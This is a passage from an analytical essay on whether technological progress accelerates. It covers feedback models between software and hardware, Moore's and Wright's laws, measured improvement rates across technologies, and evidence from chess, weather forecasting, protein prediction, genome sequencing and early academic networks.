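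φS × φH ≥ βS × βH

If the two products are equal, both fields can grow exponentially indefinitely. If the spillover product is larger, both growth rates rise and reach infinity in finite time. If it is smaller, growth fades.

The condition has the same meaning as *k*, the ratio of each gain to the one before, in Fermi's reactor. A 1 percent improvement in hardware eventually raises software by φS/βS percent, because software's own diminishing returns absorb part of the help. That improvement in software then raises hardware by φH/βH times as much. The ratio for one trip round the loop is:

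*k* = (φS/βS) × (φH/βH)

Suppose software has strong diminishing returns, with βS = 1, and hardware has weak ones, with βH = 0.2, so their product is 0.2. In the table, software starts out growing 10 percent a year, and hardware grows 1.7 to 3 times as fast, at the ratio the equations tend towards.

| Each spillover | Product of spillovers | *k* | Software growth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
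| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 5.6 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 8.8 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11.7 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | infinite since year 15 |

Spillovers of 0.4 each are too weak to keep growth going, while spillovers of 0.5 each make it explode, but both outcomes take a long time. Software's growth takes 150 years to halve with spillovers of 0.4, and 140 years to reach infinity with spillovers of 0.5. Knowing that spillovers have passed the threshold is therefore little help in predicting how soon anything dramatic will happen.

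Only the product of the spillovers matters for the threshold, so a strong link can make up for a weak one. Spillovers of 2.5 in one direction and 0.1 in the other also multiply to 0.25 and lead to an explosion.

Mutual help also speeds up growth below the threshold. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year in both fields and λ is 1, then without spillovers software grows at 1 percent a year and hardware at 5 percent. With spillovers of 0.2 each, they settle at 2.5 and 7.5 percent, and with 0.4 each, at 15 and 35 percent. The increase is large in the last case, but once the growth rates have settled, they stay constant. Someone who saw both fields growing by tens of percent a year and helping each other in many ways could easily mistake this for a self-sustaining process. But if research effort stopped growing, growth in both fields would gradually fade.

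A loop can also run through money and machines, with ideas raising output, output paying for machines, and machines helping to produce ideas. In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) published a proof for this loop by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which replaces a faulty proof in an earlier paper of his. The condition has the same form as before: growth explodes if the product of the two links' strengths exceeds one, and each link is stronger when diminishing returns are weaker.

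### Help in one direction

If computing helps biology but biology doesn't help computing, one of the two spillovers is zero, so their product is also zero. There is then no feedback loop, however strong the help, and biology's growth rises and falls with computing's. Suppose computing improves by 30 percent a year, biology has a β of 1, and the spillover from computing to biology is 0.4. Computing then adds 12 percentage points to biology's yearly growth. If computing slows to 10 percent a year, it adds 4 points.

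Accelerating returns therefore depend on whether the fields that computers improve also help to improve computing. A long list of such fields can be evidence of large benefits to patients, farmers or astronomers, but it doesn't show that this loop exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws these relationships as networks of arrows, in which an output is said to "dangle" if it helps nothing further back in the chain.

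The return link may be indirect. If a new drug raises incomes, for example, some of the extra money may pay for chip research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include such an economic loop and find that it reinforces the technological one. This link is probably weak for most single advances, because only a small part of any extra income goes into improving research tools.

### Many fields

In a longer loop, the strengths of all the links multiply. Suppose better materials improve chips, better chips improve simulation, and better simulation helps chemists find materials. If the three links have strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.2 after accounting for diminishing returns, their product is 0.9. A gain therefore shrinks by 10% on each trip round the loop, even though two of the links are stronger than 1.

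Separate loops through the same field add up, which favours the argument for accelerating returns. Suppose computing forms one loop with materials science and another with mathematics, each with a *k* of 0.6. Either loop would fade alone, but together they give 1.2, and growth explodes. Ten fields with a *k* of only 0.11 each would also be enough. Kurzweil's "intertwined technological revolutions" could therefore sustain themselves even if no pair of them could, provided that enough fields help computing in return and that the gains do combine in this way.

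For any number of fields, the calculation uses a matrix, a table with one row and one column per field. Each entry gives the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in the column's field eventually raises the row's field. Repeatedly applying the matrix to a small improvement in one field eventually multiplies the total effect by a constant average factor per step. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and growth explodes if it exceeds one. For two fields, it is the square root of *k*, because a full trip round the loop takes two steps.

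Steady exponential growth from feedback alone still requires an exact balance, and adding fields does not make that balance easier to reach. Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, studied economies with a growing population and several kinds of research that help one another. For the long-run growth rate to depend on how many people work in research, and not only on population growth and the sizes of the spillovers, the spillovers must meet two exact conditions when there are two kinds of research, and at least *k* when there are *k* kinds. Li left open whether economic incentives might push the spillovers towards the required values, since firms can invest in their ability to learn from others. The analysis covers only steady growth paths, so it does not count against explosive growth, which requires spillovers above a threshold but not an exact balance.

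Some models assume the balance from the start. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) uses a network of technologies, built from more than 36 million patents and their citations, to work out how countries should divide research money among fields. In its basic model, each field's spillover exponents, including the one for its own past work, add up to exactly one. A 1 percent advance everywhere then makes research everywhere 1 percent more productive, which cancels the diminishing returns and gives steady growth. The assumption suits a study of how to divide research money, but it means the model can't be used to test whether technology as a whole accelerates.

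Their patent data are more direct evidence about the loop. Innovation in a field responded to earlier advances in the "upstream" fields that its patents cited, but not to advances in the "downstream" fields that cited it. This pattern is consistent with one-way help, but it does not rule out longer loops, because help can pass through several fields before it returns to the first.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

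The equations above allow only a constant growth rate or growth that explodes at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) attributes this to writing every influence as a fixed power. If the yearly gain is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth is superexponential, but A stays finite at every date. This could happen if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. According to the essay, such cases are rare as long as feedback is instantaneous.

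Suppose one trip round a loop of fields that help one another always takes two years, and each trip brings a percentage gain 1.25 times as large as the last. A gain of 10 percent grows to 12.5 percent after one more trip and to about 93 percent after ten. Growth keeps accelerating, but only a limited number of trips fit into any given year, so technology never reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that an explosion at a finite date requires the time per trip to shrink rapidly towards zero. This is hard to imagine if each trip includes building a chip factory, although growth could still become extremely fast.

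The exponents can also change as technology advances, so passing the threshold today does not guarantee that growth will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a computing routine that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency. Further work can at most double its speed, so a loop that depends on it may produce only a temporary "growth spurt".

### Measuring a loop

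To find out whether a group of fields compounds, researchers need to estimate the diminishing returns in each field, the spillovers in both directions, the growth of research effort and the time per trip. The diminishing returns look easiest to measure. When growth is steady, g = λn/β, so dividing a technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives λ/β. Effort has to include equipment as well as people. If 60 percent of a budget goes to staff, whose numbers grow by 10 percent a year, and 40 percent goes to equipment, which grows by 30 percent a year, total effort grows by 18 percent a year. Counting only the staff would make research look almost twice as productive as it is.

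Spillovers distort this estimate. In the example with spillovers of 0.2 each, hardware grew by 7.5 percent a year while research effort grew by 1 percent. An economist who ignored the spillover from software would estimate hardware's β at 0.13 instead of the true 0.2. Adding the spillover to that estimate would then count it twice and make an explosion look closer than it is.

The choice of measure affects β but not *k*, provided that everyone uses the same measure throughout. If engineers measured chips by the square of their speed instead of the speed itself, hardware's β would halve, so a comparison of β between two fields depends partly on how each is measured. But the measured spillover from hardware to software would also halve, leaving *k* unchanged.

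Spillovers are harder to measure, because two fields can speed up together without helping each other, for example when a government raises funding for both. The estimates also need to be precise. With βS = 1 and βH = 0.2, the threshold lies at spillovers of about 0.45 each, so an estimate of 0.45 with a margin of error of 0.05 would not show whether growth would fade or explode.

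## How fast different technologies improve

The argument for accelerating returns starts from the premise that computing and communication improve exponentially, and for most of their history they have improved at least that fast. But polyethylene, milk and mechanical clocks have also improved roughly exponentially, though much more slowly, so exponential improvement does not set computers apart. The argument depends more on whether the rates of improvement rise together. If computers speed up research everywhere, costs in other industries should have started falling faster, in percentage terms, as computers spread.

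### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began in 1965 with a graph that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, drew from a handful of data points. As Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out, it is an observed trend and not a law of nature. Moore himself lengthened the doubling time from one year to two in 1975. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose unit cost falls by about the same percentage every year:

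cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−mt)

The rate m differs between technologies. Time is the only variable in the equation, which leaves the cause of the improvement open.

Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production, relates cost to experience instead. Each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles, the unit cost falls by the same percentage:

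cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. When the 1,000th aircraft costs $1 million, the 2,000th costs $800,000 and the 4,000th costs $640,000.

If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 10.6 percent a year, the kind of constant percentage decline that Moore's law describes. In general, the rate of decline in Moore's law, m, equals the exponent in Wright's law, w, times the growth rate of cumulative production. When that growth rate is constant, someone who sees only costs and dates can't tell the two laws apart.

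Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that production tends to grow exponentially and that Wright's law and Moore's law were nearly tied at forecasting past costs. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got similar results for 51 products. They showed that Wright's law could clearly outperform Moore's only if production growth fluctuated a great deal, and for most products it doesn't fluctuate enough.

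The two laws have different implications for accelerating returns, because under Wright's law costs fall exponentially only while production grows exponentially. If a factory with constant output cuts its costs by 20 percent between its tenth and twentieth years, it will take until year 40 to cut them by another 20 percent. Wright's law is a case of the growth equation from the previous section, with yearly production in place of research effort, λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1/w. For w = 0.32, β is 3.1, which happens to match the figure for the US economy. Growing effort is therefore enough to make costs fall exponentially, without self-reinforcing progress.

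It is still unclear how much of the improvement is due to production. Lafond and colleagues warn that lower costs may instead increase production, since a cheaper product sells more. In wartime, military need largely determines orders, which makes the causes easier to separate. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite a study of Second World War military products in which growing experience and a time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. They also cite earlier work by Magee that found exponential improvement even in fields where the number of patents, a rough measure of effort, did not grow exponentially.

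### Measured rates for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Their results therefore describe only technologies that improve.

The costs of different technologies fall at very different rates. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57 percent a year, that of hard disks by 44 percent and that of transistors by 39 percent. Solar modules became about 10 percent cheaper each year, American cars 8 percent and American milk 2 percent. The costs of most chemicals fell by between 2 and 11 percent a year.

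Farmer and Lafond modelled the logarithm of each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. After a bad year, the cost resumes its usual rate of decline from a higher level instead of returning to its old trend line. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks.

To test the model, they made forecasts from every possible date in the past, using the previous six years of data to estimate each technology's rate of improvement and forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. In a further test, forecasts improved when they used up to 17 years of past data instead of five. Constant rates would produce this result, whereas if rates had kept shifting, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Beyond 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower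 than forecast, whereas a general acceleration would have made it faster, although few series were long enough to check.

Many of the series are short, which weakens this evidence against acceleration. The cost of PVC, for example, fell by about 7 percent a year over 23 years, with typical yearly shocks of about 6 percent. The average rate over half of that series is uncertain by nearly 2 percentage points, so a rise from 6 percent in the first half to 8 percent in the second could easily be due to chance.

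The age of the data is a bigger problem. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. We can't tell from steady rates before 1972 whether cheap computers later sped up chemistry.

Solar modules are more informative because their data run to 2013. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The price fell by about 10 percent a year after 1980, which implies that it fell by about 17 percent a year before then. Solar modules therefore improved more slowly in the decades when computers became cheap and common, although the earlier rate depends heavily on a single price from 1956.

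### Estimated rates for 1,757 patent domains

Few technologies have long records of cost or performance, so Singh and colleagues estimated improvement rates from patents. They sorted about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 domains, each a set of inventions that do the same job using the same body of knowledge.

The estimates rely on the network of citations between patents. A patent has a higher centrality score when more of the citation chains connecting other patents run through it. Age and citing habits also affect this score, so the researchers compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 reshuffled networks that preserved the number and age of its citations and how many stayed within its own field. They then used the result to rank each patent among those granted in the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1.

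For 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, the average centrality of the patents had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate. Apart from a small correction, the fitted equation is:

yearly improvement rate = e^(6.22X − 4.97)

X is the average centrality of a domain's patents. A centrality of 0.3 gives an improvement rate of about 4.5 percent, 0.5 gives 15.5 percent and 0.9 gives about 190 percent. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents may benefit more from advances elsewhere, or that other fields may make more use of technologies that improve fast. Either explanation would produce the correlation, but only in the first do advances in other fields cause fast improvement.

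The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for the management of computer networks. More than 60 percent of domains improve by less than 12.5 percent a year, and almost 83 percent by less than 25 percent. Only 201 domains improve faster than computer chips, which have an estimated rate of 36.5 percent, and about half of those domains belong to computing and communications. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, and one of them covers the control of car engines.

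These differences compound over decades. At 3 percent a year, a technology improves 2.4-fold in 30 years, while at 36 percent it improves about 10,000-fold. The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the estimates.

| Domain | Estimated improvement per year | Gain over 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candles | 2.8 percent | 2.3-fold |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5 percent | 6.6-fold |
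| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1 percent | 8-fold |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3 percent | 42-fold |
| Medical diagnostics | 23.1 percent | 510-fold |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6 percent | 42,000-fold |
| Network management | 228.8 percent | 3 × 10^15-fold |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that network management became about 150,000 times better every decade. It is unclear what measurement could confirm this. Researchers have rarely measured the performance of software over long periods, so the highest estimates extend a pattern found mostly in other technologies. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15 percent of US patents. The equation is also exponential, so an error of 0.05 in a domain's centrality changes its estimated rate by more than a third.

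Broad domains can also hide fast-improving technologies. The domain for making, detecting and copying biological molecules with enzymes has an estimated improvement rate of 5.6 percent, but the cost of DNA sequencing, a closely related technology, fell by more than half every year. Singh and colleagues reply that earlier studies found less variation within domains than between them.

The overall pattern is more reliable than the ranking of the fastest technologies. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reports a maximum of 216 percent, for a different domain, but puts more than 80 percent of technologies below 25 percent. The estimates are also distributed much like Farmer and Lafond's measured rates. They support the view that rapid improvement is concentrated in computing, but they can't show whether other fields have sped up, because the method gives each domain a single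 rate for the whole period.

The number of patents in a domain explains only about 2 percent of the variation in estimated improvement rates. Singh and colleagues conclude that knowledge from other fields matters more than effort within a field. But their data compare different domains, and some may be easier to improve than others, so the data do not show what would happen if research in one domain doubled.

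### Has computing itself accelerated?

Computing has the best evidence of superexponential growth. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six series of records, covering data storage, transmission and calculation, each with and without adjustment for cost. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century, and together the six cover technologies from punch cards and mechanical calculators to optical cables and integrated circuits. In all six, doubling times shrank enough that the researchers could reject a constant exponential rate.

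They then compared three kinds of faster growth: an explosive curve, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a date when the rate changes. After a penalty for extra parameters, the two-part exponential scored better than the explosive curve in five of the six cases, and the double exponential scored worse than the explosive curve in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three. The curves are close together over the past but diverge widely in the future. If growth is explosive or double exponential, computing will keep improving at an increasing rate, whereas if it is a two-part exponential, the rate changed once and has been constant since.

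Recent hardware looks more like the second case. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes several trends that slowed or stopped. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, although chips kept gaining transistors. Memory chip capacity used to quadruple every three years (59 percent a year). From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (19 percent a year). Hard disks stopped getting much cheaper for a time after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011.

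Computing power per dollar has held up better. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every 1.7 years for recent AI chips, which is growth of about 50 percent a year, and its comparison of Nvidia's GB300 with the older P100 gives nearly the same rate. In that comparison, a GB300 costs more than five times as much as a P100 did, so buyers have gained speed partly by spending more on each chip.

In Farmer and Lafond's older data, a dollar bought about 65 percent more transistors and 57 percent more memory each year. These measures differ from the speed of AI chips, but the comparison provides no evidence that hardware improves faster now than it did decades ago. Computing power per dollar still grows exponentially, as the first premise requires, but there is much weaker evidence that its growth rate keeps rising.

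### Old technologies and new ones

A technology can keep the same improvement rate for centuries while newer technologies improve faster. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (1979), the engineer John Lienhard found this pattern in 14 examples. He measured improvement over 30 years, roughly an inventor's working life. The table converts some of his results into yearly rates.

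| Technology | What improved | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | accuracy | 1400–1920 | 2.3 percent |
| Steam power | efficiency | 1742–1850 | 3.1 percent |
| Land transport | speed | 1803–1965 | 2.1 percent |
| Aircraft | speed | 1884–1967 | 8 percent |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | height | 1926–1957 | 25 percent |
| Particle accelerators | energy | 1930–1960 | 47 percent |
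| Computers | speed | 1945–1970 | 151 percent |

Land transport kept improving at its old rate even after aircraft overtook it. Lienhard concluded that a technology's rate of improvement is set early and does not change. Technologies that began before the 1830s took roughly 40 years to improve by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among later technologies, one that began 25 years after another took half as long. He thought industrial research laboratories and professional engineers had allowed technology "to breed more technology".

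His forecast was badly wrong for some important technologies. His trend implied that a technology from the late 1950s would improve by a factor of e about every 15 months, and one invented in 1979 every eight months. Solar cells were first used in 1958, and their price fell by a factor of e about every seven years between 1956 and 2013. Nuclear electricity became commercial in 1956, and its cost rose. DNA sequencing came much closer to his forecast, improving by a factor of e about every 14 months.

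Selection probably explains part of Lienhard's trend. Several of his examples came from the *Guinness Book of World Records*, and a new technology that improves by 3 percent a year is unlikely to attract attention as quickly as a rocket or a computer. He left out size records such as the longest bridge, though some of them would have helped his case. He also excluded technologies once they were "complete", meaning further inventions could no longer improve them much. Steam power reached that point around 1850, so his rule of constant rates does not cover the slowdown that followed.

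Still, Lienhard's pattern could reconcile the findings about computing. He treated a replacement, such as the electric clock, as a new technology with its own rate of improvement. Nagy and colleagues joined successive technologies into one long series. That series would accelerate if each replacement improved faster than the technology before it, even if each technology improved at a constant rate.

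The same could happen across technology as a whole. Suppose two technologies both start at a level of 100, and one improves by 3 percent a year and the other by 36 percent. Their combined level grows by 19.5 percent in the first year and by 34 percent in the eleventh, although neither technology has accelerated. This growth rate then levels off near 36 percent, and a higher rate would require a third technology that improves even faster.

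Steady rates in older technologies are therefore evidence against the idea that computers speed up every field at once, but progress could still accelerate if new technologies replace slow ones. The new technology has to do the same work as the old one. Electric clocks could replace mechanical ones, but a faster chip can't replace milk or an oil well. In fields like dairy and oil, computers can help only by improving production or research.

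## What computers and networks have done for other research

A new research tool can lead to many later inventions. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) studied an early example. Hybrid breeding, which crosses inbred lines of maize to get a more productive plant, gave breeders a way to develop separate strains for each region of the United States, rather than one better plant for the whole country. Good strains reached some regions years later than others. Evenson and Kislev (2005), in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*, credit Griliches with calling this the "invention of a method of invention" and apply his approach to the new crop varieties that spread through developing countries.

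A method like hybrid breeding raises the rate of invention once, but computers might raise it repeatedly because they keep improving. The argument for accelerating returns assumes that computing speeds up research in other fields and that faster research yields proportionally faster progress. These assumptions are easiest to test in fields with records of both computing power and results.

### Five fields that depend on computing

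Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of the computing power used in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and oil exploration. Most earlier studies had used spending on computers, which is a poor measure of computing power when a dollar buys far more computing each year.

The measure for chess and Go was programs' Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the result of a game. For weather, it was the average error in temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The protein data came from CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Judges compare each prediction with laboratory measurements, and a perfect match scores 100. For oil, the measure was the share of BP's exploratory offshore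 wells that succeeded.

In each field, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope of each line is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing | Yearly growth in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88 percent | 38 percent |
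| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49 percent | 95 percent |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33 °F less error | 94 percent | 51 percent |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87 percent | 145 percent |
| BP's offshore wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85 percent, after removing a time trend | 70 percent |

Computing explains between 49 and 94 percent of the variation in performance, which supports the premise that it helps other fields. But each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computing as the last. If computing power doubles every two years, a tenfold increase takes 6.6 years, because ten is about 3.3 doublings. Starting from a computing power of C0, the fitted line then gives:

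computing after t years = C0 × 2^(t/2)

performance after t years = starting performance + 0.15 × b × t

Here b is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power. Each year, chess programs would gain about 36 Elo points, three-day temperature forecasts would improve by 0.05 °F, and protein predictions would improve by one point. Exponential growth in computing power thus produces linear growth in performance, the relationship Vinge feared would hold between hardware and software.

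The average error of NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell by 2.8 °F between 1972 and 2017, from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F. NOAA's computing power grew tenfold about every five and a half years, and the fitted line implies that this growth would reduce the error by 2.7 °F over the same period.

The structure of the problems helps explain these diminishing returns. If each side in a chess game has ten possible moves, a program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate a million. Each extra move therefore takes ten times as much computing. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and making the blocks half as wide takes about eight times as much computing.

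Logarithmic returns would still allow acceleration if computing power grew fast enough. If it followed Kurzweil's double exponential, its logarithm would grow exponentially, and so would performance. But recent hardware has not followed that curve, and the fast growth in the table came partly from rising budgets. Thompson and colleagues found long periods in which the cost of the computers rose by orders of magnitude. They warn that if hardware stops getting cheaper, each tenfold increase in computing will cost ten times as much.

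BP's wells show how harder problems can offset the gains from better tools. As the easy sites ran out, the success rate with a given amount of computing fell by 14 percentage points a year. Computing growth of 70 percent a year would have added back only about 10 points a year. But these estimates are fragile, because a net loss of 4 points a year would bring even a perfect success rate to zero within 25 years. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four oil companies but dropped the other three because their data were too sparse or unreliable.

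### The choice of scale

The contrast between exponential growth in computing and linear growth in chess performance comes partly from the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Measured in odds, chess programs improve exponentially, by about 23 percent a year if computing doubles every two years.

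For weather, a change of scale makes less difference. Forecast users may care more about how far ahead they can plan than about fractions of a degree. On the lines Thompson and colleagues fitted, looking one day further ahead adds roughly half a degree to the error, so each tenfold increase in computing still extends the forecast by a fixed amount, about two-thirds of a day, at the same error.

They also fitted a power law, in which a given percentage increase in computing always brings the same percentage improvement. The exponents were tiny, from 0.02 to 0.11. For three-day forecasts, ten times the computing cuts the error by about 8 percent, or 1.2 percent a year if computing doubles every two years. The power law explains 92 percent of the variation and the straight line 94 percent, too close to establish whether the improvement is linear or very slowly exponential.

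These exponents correspond to λ/β in the growth equation from earlier sections. If λ is 1, β would be about 28 for three-day forecasts and 1.7 for chess measured in odds. The estimates differ greatly, but both show diminishing returns. A change of scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, but there is no evidence that the percentage gains rise on any of these natural scales.

### Whether computing caused the gains

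Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, so Thompson and colleagues rely mainly on engineering experiments to show causation. For example, NOAA can test how much doubling a computer's speed would help by letting a forecast run for two hours instead of its usual one-hour limit. They also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that brought no benefit.

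As a statistical check, they tested whether changes in computing from one data point to the next coincided with changes in performance. The estimated gain from ten times the computing fell from 242 to 93 Elo points in chess and from 43 to 22 percentage points at BP. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a statistically significant gain, of 0.21 °F. This test probably understates the benefit because it measures immediate effects, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

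The effects of better software are harder to separate from those of faster computers, because both improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later, but needed a supercomputer to do it.

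The cleanest test of what computing alone contributes is to run the same program with more of it. Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, did this. In Thompson and colleagues' regression on its data, ten times the computing raised scores by only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. Their text gives 3 to 8 percent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. For the hardest proteins, even the text's higher figure of 3 percent is less than half of the 6.7 points they found when comparing different systems. Much of that larger gain therefore probably came from better methods, though some of those methods would have been impractical on older computers.

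The five fields are also unusually favourable cases, because computers do most of the work in them. The data measure how well computer systems perform a task, not how fast a science advances. A chemist who has to wait for reactions and clean equipment would probably gain less from a faster computer than a chess program does.

### Models that learn from data

The study's NOAA data end in 2017. Since then, machine learning has changed weather forecasting so much that the old relationship between computing and forecasts no longer holds. Conventional forecasts solve the equations of physics for the whole atmosphere, while learned models predict the weather using patterns found in decades of past weather.

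Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, compares AI weather models with conventional forecasting. GraphCast, a model Google DeepMind published in 2023, beat the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on more than 90 percent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. A year later, the company's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures.

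NOAA put its own machine-learning weather models into service on 17 December 2025. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), the main one uses up to 99.7 percent less computing than its conventional counterpart. Under the earlier trend relating computing power to accuracy, such a cut would have made temperature forecasts about 0.8 °F worse, but NOAA reports better forecasts of large-scale weather and the paths of tropical storms.

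The savings from learned weather models are smaller than they look because these models depend on the older physical ones. The technology site TechSpot quotes NOAA's Daryl Kleist as saying that much of the gain comes from training on analyses of past weather, most of which the physical models had produced. Kleist also notes that the energy savings exclude the energy used in training. Most learned models still need a physical model to estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system that skips this step and works directly from observations.

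Physical models also remain better in some of the most dangerous conditions. Lee reports that in a May 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, ECMWF's physical model consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Models that learn from past weather are naturally weaker at predicting events outside its range. NOAA now runs a system that combines both approaches.

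Protein prediction made a similar jump with AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model trained on structures that laboratories had measured over decades. It scored about 92 out of 100 at CASP. If scores kept rising by 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing, another sixteenfold increase would bring a perfect score, so the trend must flatten soon. That would reflect the scale's limit, not a slowdown in biology, since researchers can move on to harder questions such as how proteins bind to drugs.

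These cases weaken the claim that computing can produce only linear progress. Decades of expensive computing produced the archive of past weather, and machine-learning models trained on that archive then improved forecasts more than anyone could have predicted from the earlier trend. But one jump in each of two fields is too little evidence to tell whether such jumps are becoming larger or more frequent.

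### The cost of reading a genome

DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units in DNA, is the most dramatic case of a research step becoming cheaper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The table divides the series into three periods.

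| Period | Cost of sequencing a human genome | Average time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 34 months |

The cost fell about 170,000-fold in less than 21 years, an average decline of 44 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond's figure of 57 percent a year came from older data that left out most of the slow final period. Someone who drew the curve in 2011 could have taken it for superexponential progress, but the cost then fell more slowly than it had before 2007.

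The burst began when sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. This method needs computers to work out where each fragment belongs in the genome. But the fall in sequencing costs did not depend on cheaper computing alone, since it slowed after 2011 while computing kept improving.

Even the size of the burst depends on the measure. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a million bases of raw DNA fell 26-fold, while the estimated cost of a genome fell only about fivefold. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the genome estimate assumed 30 readings of each part of the genome instead of six because the fragments were much shorter than before.

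Cheap sequencing changed what biologists could study. NHGRI's centres moved from the first human genome to the chimpanzee, the honeybee and the microbes of the human gut, then to cancer and inherited diseases. From 2015, they sequenced large numbers of people to find genetic variants behind common diseases. The institute's sequencing budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, but the number of human genomes it could have paid for, if spent on nothing else, rose from about three to more than 80,000.

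Knowledge of disease did not grow nearly as much as sequencing costs fell, and the cost of developing a new drug did not collapse. Part of the reason is that the well-known curve of sequencing costs covers only the production of sequence data. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the curve leaves out assembling the genome, finding the variants in it and working out what they mean. Cheaper sequencing creates more of this work, so analysis can go from a minor expense to the main one.

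### What early computer networks did for scientists

Computers also help researchers communicate, and the spread of BITNET across American universities let economists measure the effect. BITNET was an early academic network that offered email, file transfer and mailing lists. It began in May 1981 with a link between the City University of New York and Yale, and by 1990 it connected 365 US universities. Universities joined in different years, so economists could compare those already connected with those not yet connected.

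Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied 16,495 papers in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. They tested whether each possible pair among 270 US universities published together more often once both had joined BITNET. Collaboration rose by about 40 percent on average, after accounting for changes in each university's research spending and output. It did not rise when only one of the two had joined, nor in the years before both had, which suggests that the network itself caused the increase.

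Collaboration increased most between top-tier and middle-tier universities, whose chance of working together rose by 133 percent, and among these pairs the gains were largest for universities near each other. Email apparently worked best alongside meetings in person. But the 40 percent rise started from a very low base, since only about one pair in 750 published together in a typical year. It also doesn't show whether total output grew, because the journals published a roughly constant number of papers. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they could not tell whether BITNET made research more productive overall.

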